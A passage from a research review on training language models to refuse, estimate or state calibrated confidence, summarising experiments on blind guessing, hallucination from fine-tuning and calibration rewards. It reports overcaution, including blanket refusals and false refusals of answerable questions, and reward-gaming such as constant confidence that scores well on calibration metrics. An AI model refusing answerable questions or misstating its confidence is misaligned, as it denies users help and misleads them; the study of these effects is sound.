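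Agreement among a model's repeated answers is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is true. The answers might still vary more on the questions the model gets most wrong, which would help a reader rank its estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič's averages don't settle whether they do. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with exam questions, agreement did separate right answers from wrong ones to some degree. But repeated answers can't show the size of an error they all share, and a trainer who rewards a model for matching the majority of its own answers would reward that error too.

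## Experiments that train on questions the model cannot answer

Researchers can train a model to respond to questions beyond its knowledge with the true answer, a refusal or an estimate. They have mostly taught true answers or refusals, so their experiments are indirect evidence about estimation. But the experiments show how a model learns a standard response to questions it can't answer, and how widely it then uses that response.

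### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues, whose models learned either to invent trivia answers or to say "I don't know", offer an explanation for the difference. When a model trains on a question about something it knows, it can reduce its error by drawing on that knowledge. An unfamiliar question gives it nothing to draw on, but it can still reduce its average error by learning what replies to unfamiliar questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess". Formally, it is the distribution of replies P that minimises

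Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training questions, sᵢ is the trainer's label or reward for question i, and L is the training loss. P is the same for every question. The hypothesis is that the model falls back on P whenever it later meets something unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 (7B), a small open model, on multiple-choice exam questions. In the first copy's training data, the labels A, B, C and D were equally common. In the second's, the unfamiliar questions were labeled only B or C, half of each. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split between the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

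Before fine-tuning, the researchers sampled 12 answers from the model to each trivia question and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then compared three ways of labelling the training questions.

| Labels in training | Replies to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| True answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions, true answers on the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
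| The same number of "I don't know" labels, spread at random | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

The random labels taught the model how often to abstain, but not which questions to abstain on. This resembles blanket caution in refusals. Trainers who add "I don't know" to the data therefore have to attach it to questions the model cannot answer.

The same reasoning extends to ranges, although Kang and colleagues did not test them. If a trainer scores 90% ranges with the interval score, the best single range for all unfamiliar questions runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their true answers. If that range is 100 to 1 billion, a model that fell back on it would estimate that Chicago has between 100 and 1 billion piano tuners. This range would contain the true answer to 90% of similar questions, but it would not reflect anything the model had learned about cities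 and pianos.

Most Fermi problems are partly familiar, so a model should be able to do better than that. Kang and colleagues say their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and leaves partly familiar ones open.

### How the reward sets the habit

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever reply earns the most on average across unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A model with probability p of being right therefore expects

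2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

from answering. In one version of the experiment, abstaining also cost 3 points, so answering was better whenever p was above zero. Even a random choice among four options, with p = 0.25, loses only 1.75 points on average. In the other version abstaining cost nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if p was above 0.6. This is the abstention threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose, set at 0.6 with all the points doubled.

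As the arithmetic predicts, the models that lost points for abstaining guessed more as questions became less familiar, while the models that could abstain without losing points did so more often. With this method, the trainer needs an answer key but doesn't have to find out which questions the model can answer, because the same reward applies to all of them. However, the models could already abstain when reinforcement learning began. For trivia, Kang and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" 40% of the time.

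They also scored summaries of books and films fact by fact, with 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Under this reward, a detail is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, a model with ordinary fine-tuning named a town and two sisters, and got one sister's name wrong. The model trained with rewards wrote only that the story is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. Across the summaries, the share of true facts rose from 45% to 80%, although the rewards came from a learned reward model that could make mistakes. Leaving out uncertain details while keeping likely ones is closer to honest estimation than refusing to answer.

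All of these tests used new questions of the same kind as the training questions. They show that training can teach a model a habit, but not that the habit transfers to another subject or format.

### What learning new facts does to old ones

Training a model on answers it does not know can also make it answer questions incorrectly that it previously got right. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on simple factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They varied the share of unknown facts in the training set, counting a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts.

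The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping training early avoided most of the harm. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on the facts the model had known best was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% at the end of training.

The harm extended to kinds of fact that were absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line model of test accuracy, in percent, to the share of the training set that consisted of known facts the model had learned (K) and the share that consisted of unknown facts it had learned (U):

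same kinds of fact: 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U
new kinds of fact: 36.2 + 3.2K − 3.0U

Learning unknown facts about where places are could thus lower accuracy on questions about who founded what, though by less than half as much. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge.

A follow-up study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), points to a different cause. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts first reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

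They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. If practice at answering without knowledge had caused the harm, both kinds of name should have done equal damage. Names that mixed the two did intermediate damage, which was greater when the model's internal representations of the names were closer to those of real cities.

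Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to interference. The model stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. One remedy is self-distillation, in which the trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalises the model for drifting from the copy's output probabilities. This cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, against 95% under ordinary training. Another remedy is to freeze most of the model's parameters, which protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones.

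The experiment doesn't fully rule out a learned habit, because a habit might also spread more easily between names that look alike. Kaplan and colleagues counted new errors on facts the model had known, whereas Kang and colleagues looked at replies to questions their model had never been able to answer. Both explanations could therefore be right, with interference causing the forgetting and the blind guess producing the invented answers.

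Some overconfidence arises even before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people. At first, the models gave each birthplace or employer a probability based on how common it was in the data, which is the honest answer for an unfamiliar person. As soon as they started to learn facts about particular people, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. They were still less confident about unseen people than about people in the data, and further training could build on that difference.

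Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models on biographies of new people erased much of what they knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps. Repeating old biographies alongside the new ones repaired only part of the damage. Fine-tuning a model to reproduce thousands of exact Fermi answers could therefore damage its knowledge as well as teach it to make up answers. The risk is probably smaller when reinforcement learning trains the model to give ranges, because the model never has to reproduce the answers in the key.

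Teaching a model to refuse questions instead of teaching it unknown facts avoids much of this harm. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model trained this way answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the true answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right. Refusal training therefore cut right answers from 43% to 36% of all questions and wrong answers from 57% to 22%, avoiding about five errors for each right answer lost. Longer training did not lower the refusal-trained model's accuracy on the questions it answered, but it lowered the other model's accuracy by 4 points.

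### Mathematics problems with a piece missing

In those experiments, the questions have answers that the model doesn't know. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, instead trained models on mathematics problems that have no answer, like the payphone problem with the missing rate. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems by deleting a needed fact or making it vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question.

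In one example from o3-mini's instructions, Suzanne is running a 5-kilometre race for charity. Her parents will give $10 for the first kilometre and double the amount for each kilometre after that. The rewritten version leaves out the length of the race. The instructions also told o3-mini to avoid giveaway words such as "unknown", to try solving the new problem itself, and to decline problems that didn't suit the change. When two of the researchers checked a sample, about 87% of o3-mini's rewrites were correct. The rest would have rewarded models for refusing problems they could have solved, or taught them to spot obvious flaws.

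The reward was 1 for a right answer to a normal problem, 1 for "I don't know" on a rewritten one, and 0 for anything else. For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained the same models on normal problems alone, so only correct answers earned a reward. That training removed most of the models' initial refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

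The next table compares correctness-only training with training on data that was 10% rewritten problems. The factual questions come from a set called SelfAware and include "where are all aliens located?".

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable facts | Accuracy, school maths | Accuracy, competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
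| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to refuse and lost a modest amount of accuracy. Their accuracy fell more on the competition test, but that result is uncertain because the test has only 40 problems. The smallest model barely changed on unanswerable maths, but it did learn to refuse when rewritten problems made up 30% of its training. It then refused about 90% of unanswerable questions on average.

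More unanswerable problems also meant more lost accuracy. At a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. The reward itself helps to explain why. Suppose the model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability q, and would solve it with probability a if it has an answer. Refusing earns q on average, and answering earns (1 − q)a, so refusing pays when

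q/(1 − q) > a.

If 10% of problems are unanswerable and the wording gives no clue, refusing gives a higher expected reward only when the model's chance of solving the problem, if it is answerable, is below 0.11. If half are unanswerable, refusing gives a higher expected reward on any problem the model isn't certain to solve, unless it sees some sign that the problem is answerable. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model to say "I don't know" both when a problem is unanswerable and when it is too hard, so a reader can't tell which is the case.

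### How far refusal spreads

All the training problems were mathematical, so the jump from 9% to 99% on factual questions looks like strong transfer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but two features of the experiment make that conclusion less certain.

The training and test prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such an instruction matters by including it in half of the training prompts and none of the test prompts. Correct refusals of unanswerable questions fell to zero. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model produces, and the model may never have refused during training when the instruction was absent.

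Prompts can also produce refusals without any training. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, and it refused 59% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%. With their standard prompt and no examples, the same model refused 82% of the unanswerable SelfAware questions. A high score on those questions is therefore weak evidence that training taught a model anything about its own knowledge.

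The other weakness is that all 1,032 factual questions in Shi and colleagues' test were unanswerable, and all the answerable questions were mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question, even one about the capital of France, would have scored 100% on the factual part of the test.

Wang and colleagues did include answerable factual questions. They trained two small models on trivia and mathematics, with a quarter of the mathematics problems unanswerable. A right answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so refusing scored higher on average only when the chance of being right was below 10%. The table shows the results for the versions whose reward did not depend on the model's written reasoning. SimpleQA is a set of much harder factual questions. The last column is the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers, which should be mostly refusals.

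| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trivia | 34% → 41% | 66% → 19% | 0% → 40% |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 3% → 1% | 71% → 5% | 27% → 94% |
| MiMo-7B, trivia | 37% → 43% | 62% → 27% | 2% → 30% |
| MiMo-7B, SimpleQA | 2% → 2% | 51% → 12% | 47% → 86% |

Both models refused selectively, far more often on the questions they knew least about, and both got more trivia right than before. Among the trivia questions that Qwen3-4B attempted, accuracy rose from 34% to 69%. But the training included answerable trivia, so the models could learn directly which factual questions to attempt. The results show that refusal training can help models distinguish questions they can answer from those they can't, but not that training on mathematics alone would have done so.

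The models also became more cautious in longer answers. On a test that asks for biographies, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of requests, and the average number of claims in its replies fell from 16.6 to 5.2. Wang and colleagues attribute the refusals to the training on short questions. However, they also trained the models on long answers and rewarded factual accuracy only if every claim was supported, so that training may have caused the caution instead.

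Liang and colleagues measured false refusals, meaning refusals of answerable questions. They fine-tuned the 3B Qwen model on examples of refusals with explanations, then used reinforcement learning on the problems that Shi and colleagues had created. The model lost 1 point for refusing an answerable problem. On a test drawn from the same collections as the fine-tuning examples, the share of unanswerable questions it refused rose from 9% to 68%, while the share of answerable questions it refused rose only from 19% to 20%. On an unfamiliar test, Abstain-QA, correct refusals rose only from 30% to 40%.

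The drop in correct answers is larger when the full version is compared with one trained without unanswerable problems. The version without them refused almost no answerable questions and got 67.5% of them right, compared with 57.2% for the full version. If the two were equally capable, the full version could have correctly answered about half of the answerable questions it refused. It got 72% right among those it did answer, so its refusals only loosely matched which questions it could answer correctly. Without the penalty for false refusals, the model refused 36% of answerable questions.

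Models can also refuse some kinds of unanswerable question more often than others. *TIAR* (2026) presents another reinforcement learning method for abstention and compares it with R-Tuning, an older method that fine-tunes models to refuse questions they don't know. With R-Tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 61% of maths problems with missing information and 46% of questions with false premises. Of its refusals, 99% were justified on the maths test and 73% on the false-premise test.

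Models quickly learn to refuse, even if the skill has limits. Wang and colleagues found that wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 training steps, while accuracy improved mostly afterwards. Shi and colleagues' instruction-tuned models often reached their final refusal rates within 50 steps. Similarly, people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments got almost all of their improvement from the first round of feedback. This speed suggests that models mostly learn when to use a reply they could already give.

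### Refusing and estimating

Even a model that refused exactly the right questions would not have learned to estimate. Liang and colleagues call a question unanswerable if its meaning is clear but the information provided doesn't allow a unique or reliable answer. The piano tuner question fits that description, so their reward would favour "I don't know". Shi and colleagues' reward would favour the same reply, because the model has almost no chance of giving the exact number of tuners.

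Suzanne's race shows what these rewards leave out. Charity races are often 5 or 10 kilometres long, which would make the donation $310 or $10,230. The table gives the reward for several replies under each scheme. Liang and colleagues give 0.3 for a refusal and another 0.7 if a second model agrees that the reply identifies what is missing. The table omits their separate points for correct formatting.

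| Reply | Shi and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $310 | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know | 1 | 0.3 |
| I don't know, because the length of the race is missing | 1 | 1 |
| $310 for 5 km, or $10,230 for 10 km | 0 | 0 |
| I don't know, because the length is missing, but $310 for 5 km or $10,230 for 10 km | 1 | 1 |

Neither scheme distinguishes an invented answer from an openly conditional estimate, and neither gives any extra reward for adding an estimate to a refusal. Some replies that must be true also get no reward. In another of the rewritten examples, Nadine has more than 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones, so she must have more than 30 in all, but Shi and colleagues reward only "I don't know."

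Liang and colleagues' training scheme comes closer to what estimation needs, because a model has to identify the missing figure before it can give a range for it. It raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the model both refused to answer and correctly explained why from under 1% to 55%. Without the reward for explanations, the share was still 50%, so most of the gain came from the fine-tuning examples.

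Wang and colleagues suggest a different extension, in which a model would answer firmly when confident, answer tentatively when less sure, and refuse only when its confidence is low. They note that this would need a reward that measures confidence reliably. For a Fermi problem, the tentative answer would also need a range, since a reader can't tell from "perhaps 137" whether 500 is plausible.

The rewritten problems could help train both skills. Each one has an original version that contains the deleted fact, so a trainer could reward the model for identifying what is missing and then score its range for the missing value against the original. For Suzanne's race, the correct value would be 5 kilometres. The model would partly be learning which numbers problem writers tend to use, as it would from the school water question, so the trainer would also need to test its ranges on real quantities.

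## Calibration rewards on questions with known answers

A refusal shows only that the model's confidence is low. Under a calibration reward, the model states its confidence as a number with every answer, and a trainer who has the correct answers can check that number on any subject. The experiments below are therefore the cleanest tests of transfer, although most of their questions, unlike the piano tuner question, have answers that a well-informed model could know.

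### One trained task and six unseen ones

In its main experiment, *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers gave the model eight paragraphs per question, including both of the necessary ones for a third of the questions, only one for another third and neither for the rest. The model therefore often had to work from partial evidence, which makes the task closer to estimation than ordinary trivia is.

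One question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas. The paragraphs that give the answer are missing, and the remaining ones mostly describe his French and Italian films. A model trained with a correctness-only reward answered "American". The model trained with the calibration reward inferred "French" from the films and stated 40% confidence. The answer key lists "Lithuanian-born French", and only exact matches count as right, so the stated confidence has to reflect doubt about the key's wording as well as about his nationality.

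The researchers then tested the models on six sets of questions they had not used in training. Average ECE on those sets was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.21 after training with the calibration reward. Average AUROC was 0.54, 0.50 and 0.68, respectively.

The figure of 0.46 overstates how much the correctness-only reward harmed calibration. That model had never been trained to state its confidence, and the researchers got a number from it by adding a sentence to the end of its reply. When they instead told it to analyse its own uncertainty first, its ECE was 0.39, about the same as before training. The calibration reward lowered ECE much more than this instruction did. The model trained with that reward had an ECE of 0.26 even without writing any analysis.

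The results behind these averages differ greatly between subjects. The next table compares the untrained model with the one trained on the calibration reward. It also shows the ECE the trained model would have had if it had stated 50% for every answer.

| Unseen test | Accuracy after | ECE | ECE at a constant 50% | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 12% | 0.81 → 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.77 → 0.24 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
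| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.37 → 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.38 → 0.20 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42% | 0.51 → 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.50 → 0.27 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45% | 0.49 → 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.48 → 0.25 | 0.59 → 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.14 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.00 → 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.73 |
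| Average | 56% | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |

### How much of the gain could be blanket caution

A model that stated 50% for every answer would have an average ECE of 0.23 and a Brier score of 0.25 on these tests. Being equally cautious on every question could therefore account for nearly nine-tenths of the fall in ECE and about four-fifths of the fall in the Brier score. The trained model's confidences covered the whole range from 0 to 1, but its calibration on unseen subjects was only slightly better than that of a constant 50%.

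Before training, the model was not overconfident on CommonsenseQA, just as the intelligence analysts in Kelly and Mandel's experiment were not overconfident on the true-or-false task. Its ECE rose from 0.00 before training to 0.30 afterwards. Since 91% of its answers were right, nearly all of that gap must be underconfidence, which puts its average confidence at about 61%. On SimpleQA, where 12% of its answers were right, a similar calculation gives about 46%. Accuracy therefore differed by 79 points between the two tests, but average confidence differed by only about 15. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees also adjusted their confidence far too little when questions became easier or harder.

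Someone who knew the model's accuracy on each test and stated that figure as their confidence for every question in it would have an average Brier score of 0.17. The trained model scored 0.21, which is worse, and clearly beat this strategy only on TriviaQA. The comparison is harsh, because the model could not have known its accuracy on a new subject. But a user with even a few dozen marked answers from their own field could correct much of the remaining error.

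The AUROC results are better evidence that the model learned something transferable, because a model can't raise its AUROC just by being less confident about everything. AUROC rose on all six tests, though the rise on GPQA is within the margin of error. It was calculated separately for each test, so the model could not have raised it just by recognising that school maths is easier than obscure facts.

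Some of that information was probably in the model already. The researchers measured how much probability the correctness-only model gave to the words of its own answers. On the two maths tests, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78, slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained on calibration. On SimpleQA and TriviaQA it did no better than chance, so calibration training did more than teach the model to report its output probabilities.

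Another of the paper's checks needs no answer key. If a model answers the same question several times and gives different answers, at most one can be right, so its confidences in those answers should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA the sums were close to 1. On unseen subjects they were often above 1, although the model trained only for correctness was further off. A trainer could run this check on questions with a single short answer that nobody knows. It would catch some overconfidence, but not in a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

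### Training on mathematics instead

The researchers repeated the experiment with 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers, then tested the model on five subjects outside mathematics. The benefits carried over less well. Average ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.25 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.60. Stating 50% every time would have been better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.20, and would have had a lower Brier score (0.25 against the model's 0.28).

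On SimpleQA, the maths-trained model was right 12% of the time, with an ECE of 0.54. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 90% of the time, with an ECE of 0.34. If nearly all of this error was overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, the model's average confidence was higher on SimpleQA (about 66%) than on CommonsenseQA (about 56%). Within SimpleQA, its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52), so whatever it had learned about judging maths solutions did not help it recognise when it was inventing a name.

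In a variant of this training, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 solutions, each followed by a careful analysis written by a stronger model, and then applied reinforcement learning. Calibration on the unseen subjects improved (ECE 0.18, AUROC 0.66), but accuracy there dropped to 44%, compared with 51% without the fine-tuning. The training had also spread a bad habit to these subjects, where the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. After the researchers told it not to put numbers there when the question had nothing to do with maths, accuracy recovered to 50%, but ECE rose to 0.21.

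This case is small but directly relevant to estimation training, where every answer is a number and the same habit could develop. Adding one sentence to the prompt mostly removed the habit, and training on a mixture of numerical and verbal questions might prevent it altogether.

### Repeats on other models

The HotpotQA result holds for more than one model. For OLMo-2-7B, the same training lowered average ECE on the unseen tests from 0.48 to 0.20 and raised AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65. For Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.17 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71. Oddly, Qwen3-8B was worse calibrated on the trained task, with an ECE of 0.23, than on the unseen tests.

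In *CALIBER*, a separate group (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared the original calibration reward with their own method, in which the model states its confidence both before reasoning and after answering. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on the same collection of maths problems. In their method, one Brier-type reward compares the model's first confidence number with the share of its attempts at that question that succeed. Another compares the second number with whether that particular answer is correct. The table shows results for the confidence stated after answering.

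| Unseen test | Size | ECE before | ECE, original reward | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC before | AUROC, original reward | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| GPQA | 7B | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GPQA | 30B | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
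| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Maths training improved calibration on every unseen test, which supports the original finding. Discrimination improved on the two tests of facts but hardly at all on graduate science, except in the larger model with the two-part method.

The two-part method again did worst on SimpleQA. Both models got about 5% of the questions right, so even with this method their average confidence must have been around 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger one. Another method calibrated the larger model better, with an ECE of 0.37, but had a lower AUROC. SimpleQA is only one of three tests, but it matters more than the others here because a model's exact answers to estimation questions are also nearly always wrong.

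The clearest example of blanket caution in a trained model comes from another method in this comparison, which asks for confidence only before the answer. On the maths problems, the 30B model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023, almost the best of all the methods, but an AUROC of 0.508, barely above chance, because it stated roughly its average accuracy for every question. A constant that matches accuracy on one subject need not match it on another, and the model's ECE was 0.18 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on SimpleQA.

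The two-part method also shows how little the models revise their confidence. On unseen subjects, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 points over the course of its reasoning when its answer was right, and fell by 4 when it was wrong. Both changes were in the right direction, but the model based most of its stated confidence on the question alone, before any reasoning. A person checking a Fermi estimate would hope for larger revisions, because working through the factors should reveal which guesses are shaky.

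### The cost in accuracy

In theory, the correctness-plus-Brier reward should not make answers worse, but in practice, results differ between research groups. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths and, separately, on programming. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, used science questions and tasks that require software tools. Both groups compared the original calibration reward with correctness-only training before proposing their own methods.

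| Experiment | Task | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | Maths | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Maths | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Five maths tests | 57.4% | 56.5% |
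| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 32.0% | 26.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Science | 74.5% | 65.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B | Science | 59.7% | 53.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Tool use | 65.7% | 61.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B | Tool use | 68.4% | 60.6% |

Ma and colleagues emphasise a drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems. Across their five maths tests the average loss was less than a percentage point, because the calibration reward did slightly better on three of them. The losses in programming, science and tool use are larger and harder to dismiss. The groups that reported them were promoting rival methods and may have tuned the original one less carefully, but the pattern suggests the size of the loss depends on the task.

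Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a model's parameters would most improve some objective. They prove that if a model is overconfident, and its right answers tend to carry more confidence than its wrong ones, then the gradient for accuracy and the gradient for calibration point in partly opposite directions. In their notation the overlap between the two is

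−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ),

where ℓ is the calibration loss, c the model's average confidence on a question, R whether a reply is right, and φ the confidence in that reply. For an overconfident model, ∂ℓ/∂c is positive, because more confidence means more loss. The covariance is positive too, so the overlap is negative.

Suppose half of a model's replies to a question are right and state 95% confidence, and the other half are wrong and state 85%. Its average confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 50%. Making the right replies more common would raise accuracy but also average confidence, while making the wrong ones more common would lower both.

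However, this proof compares average confidence with average accuracy, whereas the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* scores each reply separately. In the example, a right reply would earn 0.998 and a wrong one −0.723, so training would favour the right replies. The proof therefore doesn't directly explain the losses in the table. It also leaves out the easiest remedy, which is to keep the answer and change only the confidence stated after it.

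Ma and colleagues' own method uses that remedy, applying the correctness reward only to the words of the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the words that state confidence. Average accuracy on the maths tests rose to 60.8%, and ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for the original reward. They tested models only on the subject they were trained on, either maths or programming, so the results address how calibration training affects accuracy but not whether calibration transfers to other subjects.

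Their confidence reward is also not a proper score, as Tan and colleagues point out. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that blends the result of one reply with the success rate of all the replies to that question. Suppose the two parts have equal weight, 60% of the replies are right, and the model can't tell which. The target is then 0.8 for right replies and 0.3 for wrong ones. The average difference is smallest when the model reports the more common target, so its best report is 80% rather than the honest 60%. With a success rate of 40%, the best report is 20%. Squaring the difference, as Finlay and colleagues did when they adapted this method, removes the distortion.

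### Confidence that will not move

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already shows. Suppose a model writes 32 replies to a question, gets 16 right, and states 90% confidence in each. Under the correctness-plus-Brier reward, right replies receive 0.99 and wrong ones −0.81. Training makes the right replies more likely and the wrong ones less likely by equal amounts, so the two effects on the stated 90% cancel. The model never stated 50%, the honest figure, so training could not reinforce it.

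The problem is worse when the model states its confidence before answering, because the target is the same for all 32 replies. If they all state 90%, they all receive the same penalty, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Finlay and colleagues had this problem when they trained all the rewards together from the start. The confidence stated before answering collapsed to a few values and never recovered. They had to train this confidence alone first, for 400 of the smaller model's 500 training steps, until the model used a wide range of numbers.

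This may be why the calibration reward had so little effect on discrimination in Wang, Luo and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, where the model mostly moved between the same few values. Having few values is not harmful in itself, though, as long as the model uses low ones when it should. Steyvers and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4.1-mini that used 12 different confidence values on trivia and another that used 81, and the two kinds of training gave nearly the same calibration and discrimination.

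### Copying confidence from examples

Supervised training avoids the exploration problem because the trainer writes the right confidence into each example. But the trainer must first find that number for each question. Steyvers and colleagues asked the model each question ten times, took its most common answer, and recorded the share of replies that agreed with it. They used the answer key to find how often answers with that much agreement were right. On the exam questions, for example, eight matching replies out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. The training example would then pair the model's most common answer with a confidence of about 0.35.

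The answers came from the model rather than the answer key, so training left accuracy almost unchanged, and accuracy changes can't explain the gains in discrimination. After training on exam questions, school maths and trivia together, AUROC on new questions rose from 0.52 to 0.67 for exam questions, from 0.53 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.75 to 0.86 for trivia. ECE fell from 0.42–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. It started so high partly because the researchers had removed many of the questions on which all ten replies agreed, which left a harder set.

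Transfer to new subjects was weaker. The table also shows a version that the researchers trained simultaneously on a second task, in which the model chooses which of two questions it is more likely to get right.

| Unseen test | AUROC before | AUROC, ratings only | AUROC, both tasks | ECE before | ECE, ratings only | ECE, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
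| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Discrimination improved on all three tests. Calibration got worse on the questions about common misconceptions, the one test where it had been good, as it did on CommonsenseQA in the reinforcement learning experiment. The method probably explains this. How likely an answer is to be correct at a given level of agreement depends on the subject, and a misconception is the kind of error that a model repeats ten times out of ten. A model that has learned how agreement relates to accuracy on exam questions will apply that relationship where it doesn't hold.

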